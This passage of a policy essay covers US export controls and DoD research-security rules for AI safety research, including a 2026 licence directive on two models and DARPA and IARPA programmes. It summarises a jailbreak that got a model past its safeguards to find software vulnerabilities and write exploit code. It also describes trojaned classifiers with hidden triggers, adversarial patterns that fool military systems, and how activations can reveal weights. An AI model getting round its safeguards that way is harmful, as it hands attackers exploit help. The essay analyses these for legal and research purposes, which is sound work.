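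The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop with a proposal to DARPA. Nearly every page of the proposal had an export-control marking. Nobody opened the electronic files, but while in China Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

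A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud. He was sentenced to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. JD Supra's *Prison Time and Export Controls* dates the sentence to July 2009. The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011, and his petition to the Supreme Court failed, according to Export Law Blog.

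Roth argued on appeal that the data did not concern a defense article, because the project would test the actuators on a civilian aircraft before a military one. Martin rejected this. The regulations cover information required for a defense article's design and development, so they apply from the early stages of a project whose final goal is a military drone.

Roth had also told Witherspoon that his subject was in the public domain. The opinion does not analyse the exclusion for university research, but the exclusion would not have helped him. The government was paying for the work, the agreements barred foreign nationals, and the Air Force had identified particular reports as controlled. The ITAR do not treat research under such terms as fundamental, even on a campus. The exclusion also covers only information, and the Force Stand was equipment.

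Roth knew that the project used applied research money (6.2) and inferred that export controls applied. That inference is now outdated, because under DoD's 2008 and 2010 memoranda the presumption is that export controls do not apply to 6.2 work on campus. A researcher today should check the award's terms before drawing any conclusion from its budget code.

The case is less frightening for someone who makes an honest mistake, because the government had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful. It did not have to prove that he knew the items were on the official list of defense articles. The trial judge told the jury that if Roth believed in good faith that his conduct was legal, this was in effect a defense, because he would not have acted wilfully. Roth's business partner and his university had both told him that the data were controlled.

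### A public image classifier and a weapon's target-recognition system

A university team wants to know which printed patterns make an image classifier misidentify a truck. It uses a classifier and photographs that are publicly available. One author is a doctoral student from China and another works in Germany. The team's DoD grant doesn't require approval before publication or limit who can take part.

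The research meets every condition in section 734.8. The student can see all the code, the German coauthor can receive drafts, and the team can post the paper, the patterns and the software. The exclusion applies even if the military finds the patterns useful. If the team permanently withholds its ten most effective patterns, only those ten become subject to the EAR.

A defense contractor then asks the team to repeat the study on a missile's target-recognition system, under an agreement that gives access only to US persons and requires approval to publish. Although the experiments might use nearly the same code, the ITAR definition of technical data includes information required to test or modify a defense article. A list of patterns that fool the recognition system, with advice on how to fix it, would very likely qualify. Neither the Chinese student nor the coauthor in Germany could see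 the results without a licence, and the team could publish only what the government approved.

The general method should remain outside export controls, since the team has already published it. BIS applies similar reasoning to a civil aircraft switch that a company modifies for military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its civilian classification, and only the technology needed to turn the civil switch into the military one gets the military classification. The example comes from the EAR, so it is only an analogy for a missile.

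*Roth* is a reason not to take the analogy too far. If the contractor's project began with a phase on public photographs and ended with the missile, the government could argue that even the early results were part of developing a weapon. The team would be safer finishing and publishing the general study under its own unrestricted grant before signing the contractor's agreement.

A nonprofit or a company would be in much the same position as the university in both studies. The type of institution would matter more in a case that fell between the two. If a team with no restrictive agreement used public information to build a close copy of the missile's recognition system, then found patterns that fool it, the results might be technical data about a defense article, even though nobody had limited their publication. A university could argue that its work was fundamental research under the ITAR,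 but a nonprofit could not, and it would be wise to ask the State Department whether the results were controlled before posting them.

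## Export controls and company terms on the models being studied

The companies that own the most capable language models do not release the weights. A safety team that wants to study one of these models needs the company's permission and may receive material that is subject to export controls. The permission requirement or the export controls can limit the team even if its defense award leaves it free to publish.

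### What the team receives and what it makes

The fundamental-research exclusion in section 734.8 covers what research produces. Under Note 1 to paragraph (a), it does not cover technology or software subject to the EAR "that is released to conduct fundamental research", so a company's controlled file stays controlled when a university uses it in an open project.

Suppose an AI company lends a university interpretability team an unreleased language model, along with a document describing its design and training. The team has the model's weights, so it can run the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text.

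The weights and the document are inputs, so the exclusion does not cover them. If the team trains the model a little further, the new copy is still mostly the company's file, so the team should treat it as an input too. The activations did not exist until the team ran the model, so they arise during the research, and the exclusion should cover them if the team intends to publish them and is free to do so. If the company had run the model and sent the team the activations, they would be an input.

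Activations can also reveal a model's weights. Many layers multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 5,000 entries, then 5,000 independent pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to solve for *W*, apart from rounding errors, and interpretability researchers often record millions. If a team published the activations on both sides of such a layer, readers could calculate that part of the confidential model. Activations from a single point in the network do not allow this calculation.

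Note 1 alone does not create a licence requirement. Unreleased weights are subject to the EAR, but the control list has no entry for model weights, so they would ordinarily be EAR99, and the team could share them with a colleague in Canada without a licence. The note matters when the Commerce Department puts a control on a model, which it has done twice since the start of 2025.

The note also refers to the rule on sharing material before publication. A developer that plans to release a model's weights next month could probably rely on that rule to give an early copy to a laboratory with foreign students. But the rule's wording fits papers better than models, so the developer should put its release plans in writing.

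### The 2025 control on closed weights

The first control was entry 4E091 on the control list. BIS's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion created it in January 2025 to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that exporting such weights to any destination would have required a licence. BIS would have presumed against granting one to any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany.

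The threshold was designed to rise as published models improved. The entry did not cover a model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, so each stronger open release would have exempted some closed models from the control.

The rule also made an exception to the deemed-export requirement for "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the listed countries. An AI company's foreign engineers could therefore have kept working on its weights, but a visiting doctoral student might not have qualified. As a result, an academic team could have faced more restrictions than the company whose model it was studying.

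BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in its May 2026 decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it. BIS removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. For those 18 months, a laboratory that wanted to show covered weights to a student from China had to either follow the written licence requirement or rely on a press release saying it would not be enforced.

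### The June 2026 directive

The second control took effect within hours. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter and reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement included deemed exports and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),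 applied even to the company's foreign employees in the United States, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited:

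- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

A finding in adversarial robustness prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

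Officials gave a different account. Lawrence (2026) reported that one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's assessment of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but its claim is at least specific enough for others to test, unlike Kessler's.

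Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

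Under the controls, a foreign student on a safety project could not have used Fable 5, even if the project met every condition of section 734.8, because Commerce was treating the model itself as the controlled item. But the licence requirement applied only to the models, so a team that had already finished its experiments could still have published a paper about how Fable 5 behaves.

### Whether using a model is an export

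Commerce's theory was new. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the regulations. Someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer sees neither the model's weights nor its code, so the exchange is hard to call a release, and therefore a deemed export. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from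 it with a lot of work.

I find this persuasive for ordinary use through a public interface. It is much less reassuring for a team that works with the weights, as most interpretability research requires, because even by the essay's account, access to them is probably a release of technology.

A court may not settle the question soon. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

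### The position in late 2026

Now that entry 4E091 is gone and the June letters have been withdrawn, no export control specifically lists language models or their weights. Unreleased weights are still subject to the EAR, including its restrictions on certain users, such as foreign military-intelligence agencies.

Commerce can send another letter at any time. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier models and pointed to the June executive order on AI, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. He added that companies that do not take part now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

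In October, Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, called export controls an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Neither of Anthropic's June statements mentions such a refusal.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what standard he applied and whether it would apply to other developers. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds. That might restrict more models,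 but before starting a two-year project, a research team could check whether its model was likely to be affected.

### What a company may review

A company that lends a confidential model will want to review the paper before publication. Under the EAR, a sponsor can check a paper for its own secrets without affecting the fundamental-research exclusion, so the company could ask the team to remove the number of layers or a description of the training data.

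But section 734.8 mentions only sponsors, and a company that supplies a model but no money may not count as one. Free access to an expensive model looks much like sponsorship, but BIS may not agree. The team could ask BIS, or have the agreement describe the company as a sponsor that contributes the model.

If the company can veto findings, such as a report that its model gives false explanations of its own reasoning, the fundamental-research exclusion does not apply until the company consents or the restriction expires. The results would often be EAR99, so the greater loss may be the team's fundamental-research status with DoD, because NSDD-189 distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research. Signing a company form that contains such a veto could undermine a written determination the team has already obtained from its contracting officer.

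Many agreements could define confidential information to include anything "derived from" the model, which would cover every interpretability finding. The company could then block the whole paper while appearing to check only for its secrets. The text of the rule weighs against treating this as an acceptable review, since the company supplied the weights and the team produced the finding. The agreement should limit confidential information to what the company hands over and identifies as confidential, and should set a deadline after which the team may publish.

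Access agreements will matter more if defense programmes supply frontier models to universities, as DARPA plans to do in AI Forge.

### One study with three kinds of access

A university team with an unrestricted DoD grant wants to know whether a language model has an internal signal when it is about to answer wrongly. The team plans to ask the model 50,000 questions, record its activations, and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict errors from them. One team member is a doctoral student from China.

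| | Open-weight model | Public interface | Confidential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team can study | Activations and answers | Usually only answers | Activations and answers |
| Controlled inputs | None, because the weights are published | Probably none, though Commerce disagreed in June 2026 | Weights and technical documents |
| The student's access | Full | Full, unless Commerce restricts the model | Only after an export check, and if the company agrees |
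| Company's control over the paper | None, apart from the model's licence | Terms of use | Access agreement |
| What the team can release | Paper, code, probe and activations | Paper, code, questions and, if the terms allow, answers | Paper and code; probe and activations if the company agrees |
| Effect of another letter like June's | None | The student loses access, and perhaps everyone does | The student loses access |

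The public interface doesn't expose activations, so the team can only ask the model how confident it is and compare the replies with its mistakes, which reveals little about any internal signal. The company can also change the system during the experiment. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic notifies the user, but a script sending 50,000 questions might not record the notice, and the team would then attribute some of the older model's errors to Fable 5.

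Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If the team took some of its questions from a DoD document marked as CUI, it would be putting controlled information on the company's servers.

The version with confidential weights would give the most valuable result, because the signal might look different in a model far more capable than any the team can download. It would also be the hardest to check. The team could publish the probe's accuracy, but outsiders would need the company's permission to repeat the experiment. Outsiders could run the same code on an open-weight model to confirm that the method works, but they would still have to trust the team about the confidential one.

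## Limits on foreign researchers and collaborators

A limit on who may work on a project can end the project's open status, even if nobody restricts the paper. Under DoD's guidance on contracted fundamental research, officials should avoid restrictions on foreign researchers as well as on publication. Under export rules, a limit on foreign participants, like a term requiring approval to publish, can suspend the fundamental-research exclusion in the EAR and end it in the ITAR. AAU and COGR counted such limits in their surveys partly for this reason. A university that accepts a ban on foreign students may have to check the export rules before anyone on the team shows unpublished code to a foreign colleague.

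The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) explains that research security mostly concerns the relationships and behaviour of researchers, while classification and export controls restrict information. For example, a research-security reviewer might ask whether a professor has a second job at a Chinese university, but would not ask to read the professor's next paper.

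### How DoD reviews a proposal

DoD published its policy on security reviews of fundamental research in June 2023, to carry out National Security Presidential Memorandum 33. *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* (Nair, 2023) describes the process. Officials first select proposals on technical merit. Reviewers then confirm that the work is fundamental research and check the disclosures of each "covered individual" against public sources. Covered individuals are the people the university designates as essential to the project, such as the principal investigator, and would not usually include a doctoral student.

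If the reviewers find no risk that needs mitigation, the review should not delay the award. If they find one, DoD prefers to reduce the risk and fund the project. It might require extra training, more frequent progress reports or copies of a researcher's foreign contracts. It can also ask a researcher to resign from a foreign post, or ask the university to replace them on the project. DoD may reject a proposal only if it can't mitigate the risk or if the law requires rejection. It must give its reasons in writing, and the university can challenge the decision.

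None of these measures gives DoD a right to approve papers. But officials choose the measures case by case, so a university should check that a mitigation plan does not add such a right. Replacing a researcher is also hard to reconcile with DoD's guidance against limits on foreign researchers. The best defense is that DoD is responding to one person's conflict of interest, not their citizenship. A university that agrees to replace someone should make sure the plan describes that conflict. A plan that excluded all Chinese citizens would look much more like the participant limits that suspend the export exclusion.

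### The 2026 decision matrix

Reviewers use a decision matrix that DoD updates every year. The Department of War (2026) released the current version in March. It has four factors, and its countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Factor | DoD cannot fund the project if | DoD requires mitigation if, in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | A covered individual is taking part in a malign programme | The individual took part in one, or published with a participant |
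| Funding | No automatic bar | The individual received money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | No automatic bar | The individual sought a patent on US-funded work in a country of concern first, or shared a patent with someone at a listed entity |
| Listed entities | The project involves active collaboration with a listed entity or its employees, or would fund them | The individual had an affiliation with a listed entity, or published with someone who has one |

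A talent programme is malign if it rewards researchers for conduct such as transferring unpublished data without permission or hiding the arrangement from their employer, and if a country of concern or a listed institution sponsors it.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, reviewers this year began looking back five years instead of ten and checking 13 government lists instead of four. A visiting post from eight years ago is therefore less likely to matter, but a recent one is more likely to involve a listed entity.

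The need for mitigation depends on a researcher's ties, not citizenship, so an American who recently held an honorary post at a listed Chinese university needs it and a Chinese citizen with no relevant ties does not. A postdoctoral position counts as an affiliation, but time as a student does not. In practice, researchers who began their careers in China will need mitigation more often than others.

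The matrix also bars universities from using DoD money for fundamental research that uses equipment from a listed entity. Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* reports that DoD officials told universities this restriction applies to individual future projects, not whole campuses. For interpretability teams, it is unclear whether the restriction covers work on an open-weight model from a listed Chinese company. Downloading a public file is not obviously a collaboration with the company or a use of its equipment, but the matrix does not define "equipment". A team should ask DoD before building a proposal around such a model.

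### How coauthorship counts

DoD has tightened its rules on coauthorship since the first matrix. In 2023 it only suggested mitigation when a researcher had published with a participant in a foreign talent programme. It now requires mitigation if the programme is malign or the coauthor is affiliated with a listed entity. Coauthorship still "should not be a basis for rejection", according to a note in the matrix. Collaborations with none of the risk factors need no mitigation.

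Suppose that two years ago a professor published a paper on a public language model with a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is on one of the lists. The professor now applies for a DoD grant to continue the work alone. DoD would require some mitigation, perhaps extra reporting, but could not reject the proposal over the paper. If the proposal named the Shanghai researcher as a collaborator, DoD could not fund it unless a senior official found that a waiver served national security.

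The professor could still coauthor a paper with the Shanghai researcher on a separate project that DoD does not fund. No rule in the matrix forbids it, but the paper would count in the professor's next DoD review.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* discourages collaboration more than the matrix does. It warns that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution is a "compliance risk" that may affect eligibility for federal funding. A researcher who read the warning but not the matrix might reasonably drop the coauthor.

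Large author lists make these limits harder to manage. Hogan Lovells points out that many papers have international authors who contributed very little. The interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors. If one of them worked at a listed university, DoD would require mitigation from any of the others who led a proposal in the next five years.

Northwestern University advises researchers that if a former student has moved, the paper should name the institution where the student did the work. Naming a new employer that is on a list could affect the professor's next review, even though the student did nothing for that employer while working on the paper.

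### The January 2026 memorandum

Several of these changes followed a memorandum from Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, which DoD announced in January and summarised in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The memorandum creates a shared repository of risk reviews. It also contains the ban on funding listed Chinese military companies and the call for automated vetting that the White House repeated in its August strategy.

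Each year, DoD must also spot-check every fundamental-research award with mitigation measures and at least 25 percent of the others, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026). A team could therefore face new questions about its collaborators partway through a grant. The shared repository should make reviews more consistent, but it could also spread one office's mistake about a researcher to every other office.

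One provision of the memorandum affects what researchers publish. Northwestern University reports that it requires grant numbers in all publications, which will make it easier to connect a DoD award with a paper's foreign authors. The university tells researchers to cite only grants that supported the study and to state which author each grant funded, because a reader might otherwise conclude that DoD had funded a Chinese coauthor.

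### The section 1286 and 1260H lists

Two of the 13 lists matter most here, and both are named after sections of defense authorization acts. The section 1286 list identifies foreign institutions that DoD considers a threat to the research it funds. According to MeriTalk, DoD published an update on 23 July 2026 with 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

Many of the entries are military academies, but the list also includes civilian universities with large AI groups, such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China. It includes only one policy centre at Tsinghua University. An American researcher can therefore co-author papers with most of Tsinghua's computer scientists without this list causing a problem, though some of them may have other ties that would cause one.

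The section 1260H list names Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The matrix treats a coauthor at a listed company's AI laboratory the same as one at a listed university, so the list affects authorship. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026) reports that Congress added entities to the list in the defense act for 2026 and told DoD to consider adding the listed companies to other restriction lists. The same act extended the ban on funding research with section 1286 institutions.

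AIP reported that Congress left a broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, out of the 2026 act after higher-education associations opposed it. The bill came from a House committee's investigation of DoD-funded research. Michael's memorandum adopted versions of several of the committee's recommendations anyway.

### The August 2026 order

On 17 August DoD ordered 30 universities to examine their ties with section 1286 institutions and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded cultural centres. It gave them until 31 August to complete an audit, assess whether the ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and report what they had done. They also had to adopt mitigation plans, which included ending problematic partnerships. Universities that did not comply risked losing eligibility for all future federal research funding.

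DoD did not name the 30 universities, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*). DefenseScoop named others, including Stony Brook and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and reported that DoD had not disclosed why it chose them.

The order does not forbid any publication, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reads it as requiring universities to end partnerships only "where appropriate". But two weeks is little time to examine research ties across a large university. Ending a doubtful partnership would often be quicker than showing it was harmless, and the researchers would then lose their coauthors even though no one had found a problem with the work.

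### The case for vetting

The government's main evidence about DoD-funded research comes from an investigation by the House Select Committee on China. The committee's *ICYMI* (2026) reports that about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 involved collaboration with Chinese entities, including more than 700 with entities affiliated with China's defense research and industrial base.

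These figures show that the collaborations were common, but they don't show theft. The papers were public, so Chinese laboratories could have read them without coauthoring them. Roth's conviction is better evidence of diversion, but he broke export rules that already existed.

The Corson report makes a stronger argument about practical know-how, which never appears in a paper. A visiting researcher may see failed experiments, unreleased code and plans for the next project. Nair adds that foreign funding can create conflicting obligations, and that filing a patent abroad first can be a sign of an undisclosed agreement. These are good reasons to check contracts and joint laboratories, but weaker reasons to penalise someone for an old paper on a public model, especially if the authors released all their code.

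### What universities fear, and what the evidence shows

Universities mostly accept the need for some vetting. The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, helped DoD develop the first section 1286 list. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, told Hollingsworth that most members had moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions in the following years. She objected that the August order implied wrongdoing without evidence, and worried that DoD would hold universities responsible for partnerships formed before the list existed.

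Spreitzer's account suggests that a list can change behaviour without a ban on publication. DoD wanted researchers to move away from listed institutions. The more serious concern is that they will also avoid Chinese colleagues with no listed ties, because checking takes time and a mistake could lose them a grant. Northwestern University already tells its researchers to vet current and planned coauthors carefully, particularly those with affiliations in countries of concern. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) described a "steady erosion" of research ties that harms both countries. Neither their comments nor Spreitzer's account measures how much of that erosion DoD's reviews caused.

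Visa policy would make it harder to measure how limits on foreign researchers affect collaboration. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) describes two policies that observers think discourage foreign talent: a $100,000 fee for some skilled-worker visas and a four-year cap on student visas, due to take effect in September. If American AI papers have fewer Chinese coauthors next year, those policies may be part of the reason.

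The most careful official study, GAO's *Research Security* (January 2026), examined safeguards against discrimination at five agencies, including DoD, and found that none of the agencies had assessed whether its safeguards worked. DoD had several layers of review and a written process for mitigation and appeals. But it had not finalised the process GAO recommended in 2020 for handling researchers who fail to disclose foreign ties, and its formal training on nondiscrimination was still in development.

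Only the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had data that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could use to compare racial groups. NIH had received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence by November 2024, and 570 of them involved China. Most of the cases NIH reviewed involved researchers who identified as Asian, but GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases where NIH found serious violations. If NIH had pursued Asian researchers on weaker evidence, that share should have been lower for them. This is some evidence against discrimination, though NIH also decided which violations were serious.

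The result can't be applied to DoD because DoD reviews every fundamental-research proposal it selects, while NIH investigates when someone reports a suspicion. DoD officials told GAO that they did not plan to collect demographic data, citing a lack of resources and researchers' likely concerns about how DoD would use the information. GAO also heard that universities may put their relationship with a funding agency ahead of defending a researcher, and a scientist whom DoD wants removed from a project may be able to appeal only through their employer.

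## What defense AI programmes have allowed researchers to publish

All these rules give officials a good deal of discretion, so this section examines how they have used it. GARD, TrojAI and SABER all dealt with deliberate attacks on AI, but their work ranged from defending public image classifiers to attacking military drones. AI Forge, which invited universities to take part in June 2026, is the best current test of how officials use their discretion because it funds interpretability and robustness research.

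### GARD and its public tools

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) was a call for research on defending machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them. The programme was to last four years. Some teams would develop theory and defenses for images, audio and video, and another would build a testbed to compare the defenses.

DARPA quoted NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research and did not expect to apply "publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for such research. It could still fund projects that did not qualify, but it would either work with the applicants to change the project until it was fundamental or make restrictions a condition of the award. It also kept the exception in DoD's memoranda for results highly likely to disclose how military systems perform.

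DARPA also required the theory and defense teams to deliver publications, and every team to deliver source code and representative data. In the second phase, at least two of the theory papers were supposed to give general results to the wider research community. Code delivered to DARPA does not automatically become public, but DARPA had its own reason to let researchers publish papers, because it judged progress partly by them.

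The GARD programme excluded the most sensitive kind of output, new attacks, from its scope. Teams were to test their defenses only against attacks that other researchers had already published. If the literature did not contain enough attacks, the government would negotiate a change to the work. A GARD paper might therefore report that a defense had failed against a known attack, but it was unlikely to introduce a new one.

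DARPA was less careful when it explained how the rules on controlled information applied. It told applicants that every contract would include the DFARS clauses on disclosure and safeguarding, but that these would not apply to fundamental research because the definition of controlled technical information "clearly exempts" such work. The definition exempts only information that is already lawfully public. DARPA's conclusion still matched DoD policy, and DoD's 2021 guidance later supported it better. But a team with a procurement contract would have needed a written determination from the contracting officer.

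Much of GARD's work became public. In 2021 researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google released a shared set of resources, which DARPA publicised. The set included Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defenses, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attack and defense code that IBM had started before GARD. MITRE contributed APRICOT, a dataset of more than 1,000 photographs that include printed patterns that can fool object detectors.

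Of these, APRICOT provides the most useful evidence about publication. Its photographs contain the actual attacks, so DARPA was willing to let researchers publish more than a description of them. However, the patterns targeted publicly available detectors, and releasing them did not reveal a weakness in any particular military system.

### TrojAI's datasets and leaderboards

IARPA's TrojAI programme also began in 2019. It looked for ways to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training. A trojaned classifier might identify most road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign.

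The standards agency NIST ran the tests as a series of public competitions. For each round it prepared a large set of models, some clean and some with trojans, and posted a training set with the answers. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and teams without IARPA funding could enter.

NIST kept the test models hidden so that nobody could tune a detector to them. This is ordinary scientific practice and has nothing to do with national security. NIST later also released the hidden models from its early image-classification rounds.

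A trojaned model is a working example of an attack, and here the government distributed many of them. The danger was small because NIST had made the models for the competition and nobody relied on them. A trojan in a model that an intelligence agency used would be far more sensitive, and IARPA might require approval before researchers published a paper about it.

The leaderboard also made some disappointing results visible. A detector's low score can appear in the table even if the researcher never writes a paper about it.

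### SABER and attacks on military systems

SABER, the 2025 call for tools to attack the AI in military ground vehicles and drones, came from the same DARPA office as GARD. DARPA argued that open research had not shown how well such attacks work in realistic conditions, which SABER was intended to measure. In most published experiments, the attacker has the model's weights and controls its input exactly. In the field, a printed pattern has to work from changing distances and angles, in glare and bad weather, and an attacker who wants the weights has to steal them. Published results therefore give an upper limit on how well attacks work.

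A government team will use the researchers' tools in two nine-month exercises. In the first, it will try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it will try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Both exercises involve recently developed systems meant for operational use.

DARPA scores the attacks with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

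ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the θs are weights that reflect how much each factor matters in a given operation. Suppose each weight is one third, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and the vehicle under attack keeps 80 percent of its normal speed. The denominator is then 0.6 and the score is about 1.67. If a better tool cuts the vehicle to 50 percent of its normal speed, the denominator falls to 0.5 and the score rises to 2. This 20 percent improvement is DARPA's target for the sixth month of each exercise.

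*P* describes how a military system performs, so it is the kind of number DoD's exception covers. The percentage improvement in the overall score reveals much less, because a reader can't tell whether the attack slowed the vehicle more or became cheaper. DARPA might be able to release that figure, but other researchers couldn't learn from it how well laboratory attacks work in the field, which is the question SABER was set up to answer.

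DARPA's restrictions on SABER fit the sensitivity of the work. A lead organisation needed permission to publish, and had to have at least three managers who were US citizens with Secret clearances and enough technical staff with clearances. Applicants who wanted money for conference travel had to explain how the conference would help the project and how they would limit the cost and delay. DARPA also plans for the government team to collect the attack procedures and lessons for "further dissemination in support of technology transition", which probably means circulating them to military testers rather than publishing them.

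DARPA has published the programme's design, scoring formula and targets. It is too early to judge the research record, because proposals were due in May 2025 and the work takes two years. Many of the papers would not have appeared yet even under open terms.

### Whether terms tighten as work nears the field

GARD and SABER make a useful comparison because the same office ran both and both concerned attacks on AI.

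| | GARD (2019) | SABER (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Defend models against published attacks | Build tools to attack AI in military vehicles and drones |
| Possible agreements | Contract, grant, cooperative agreement or other transaction | Contract or other transaction |
| Publication | No restrictions expected on fundamental research | DARPA's permission expected |
| Controlled information | Safeguards not required for fundamental research | Work expected at unclassified, CUI and Secret levels |
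| Foreign participants | Allowed, subject to export and security rules | Barred |

SABER's publication terms are much stricter than GARD's, but the programmes differ in more than their closeness to field use. SABER's teams build attacks rather than the defenses GARD's teams built, and its call came six years later. A stricter attitude to research security in general could explain some of the change.

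TrojAI released working attacks as trojaned models, and GARD released them as printed patterns, so agencies do not seem to have kept work secret just because it was an attack. A connection to a particular military system seems to matter more, which also fits DoD's written exception. However, three programmes are a small sample, and TrojAI belonged to a different agency.

Safety researchers can publish freely about how public models fail in a laboratory, but they may not be able to report whether the same failures happen where people's lives depend on the system.

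### How AI Forge works

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, robustness and AI control, research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the resulting research challenges. DARPA developed them with NSF and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. *AI Forge* argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff.

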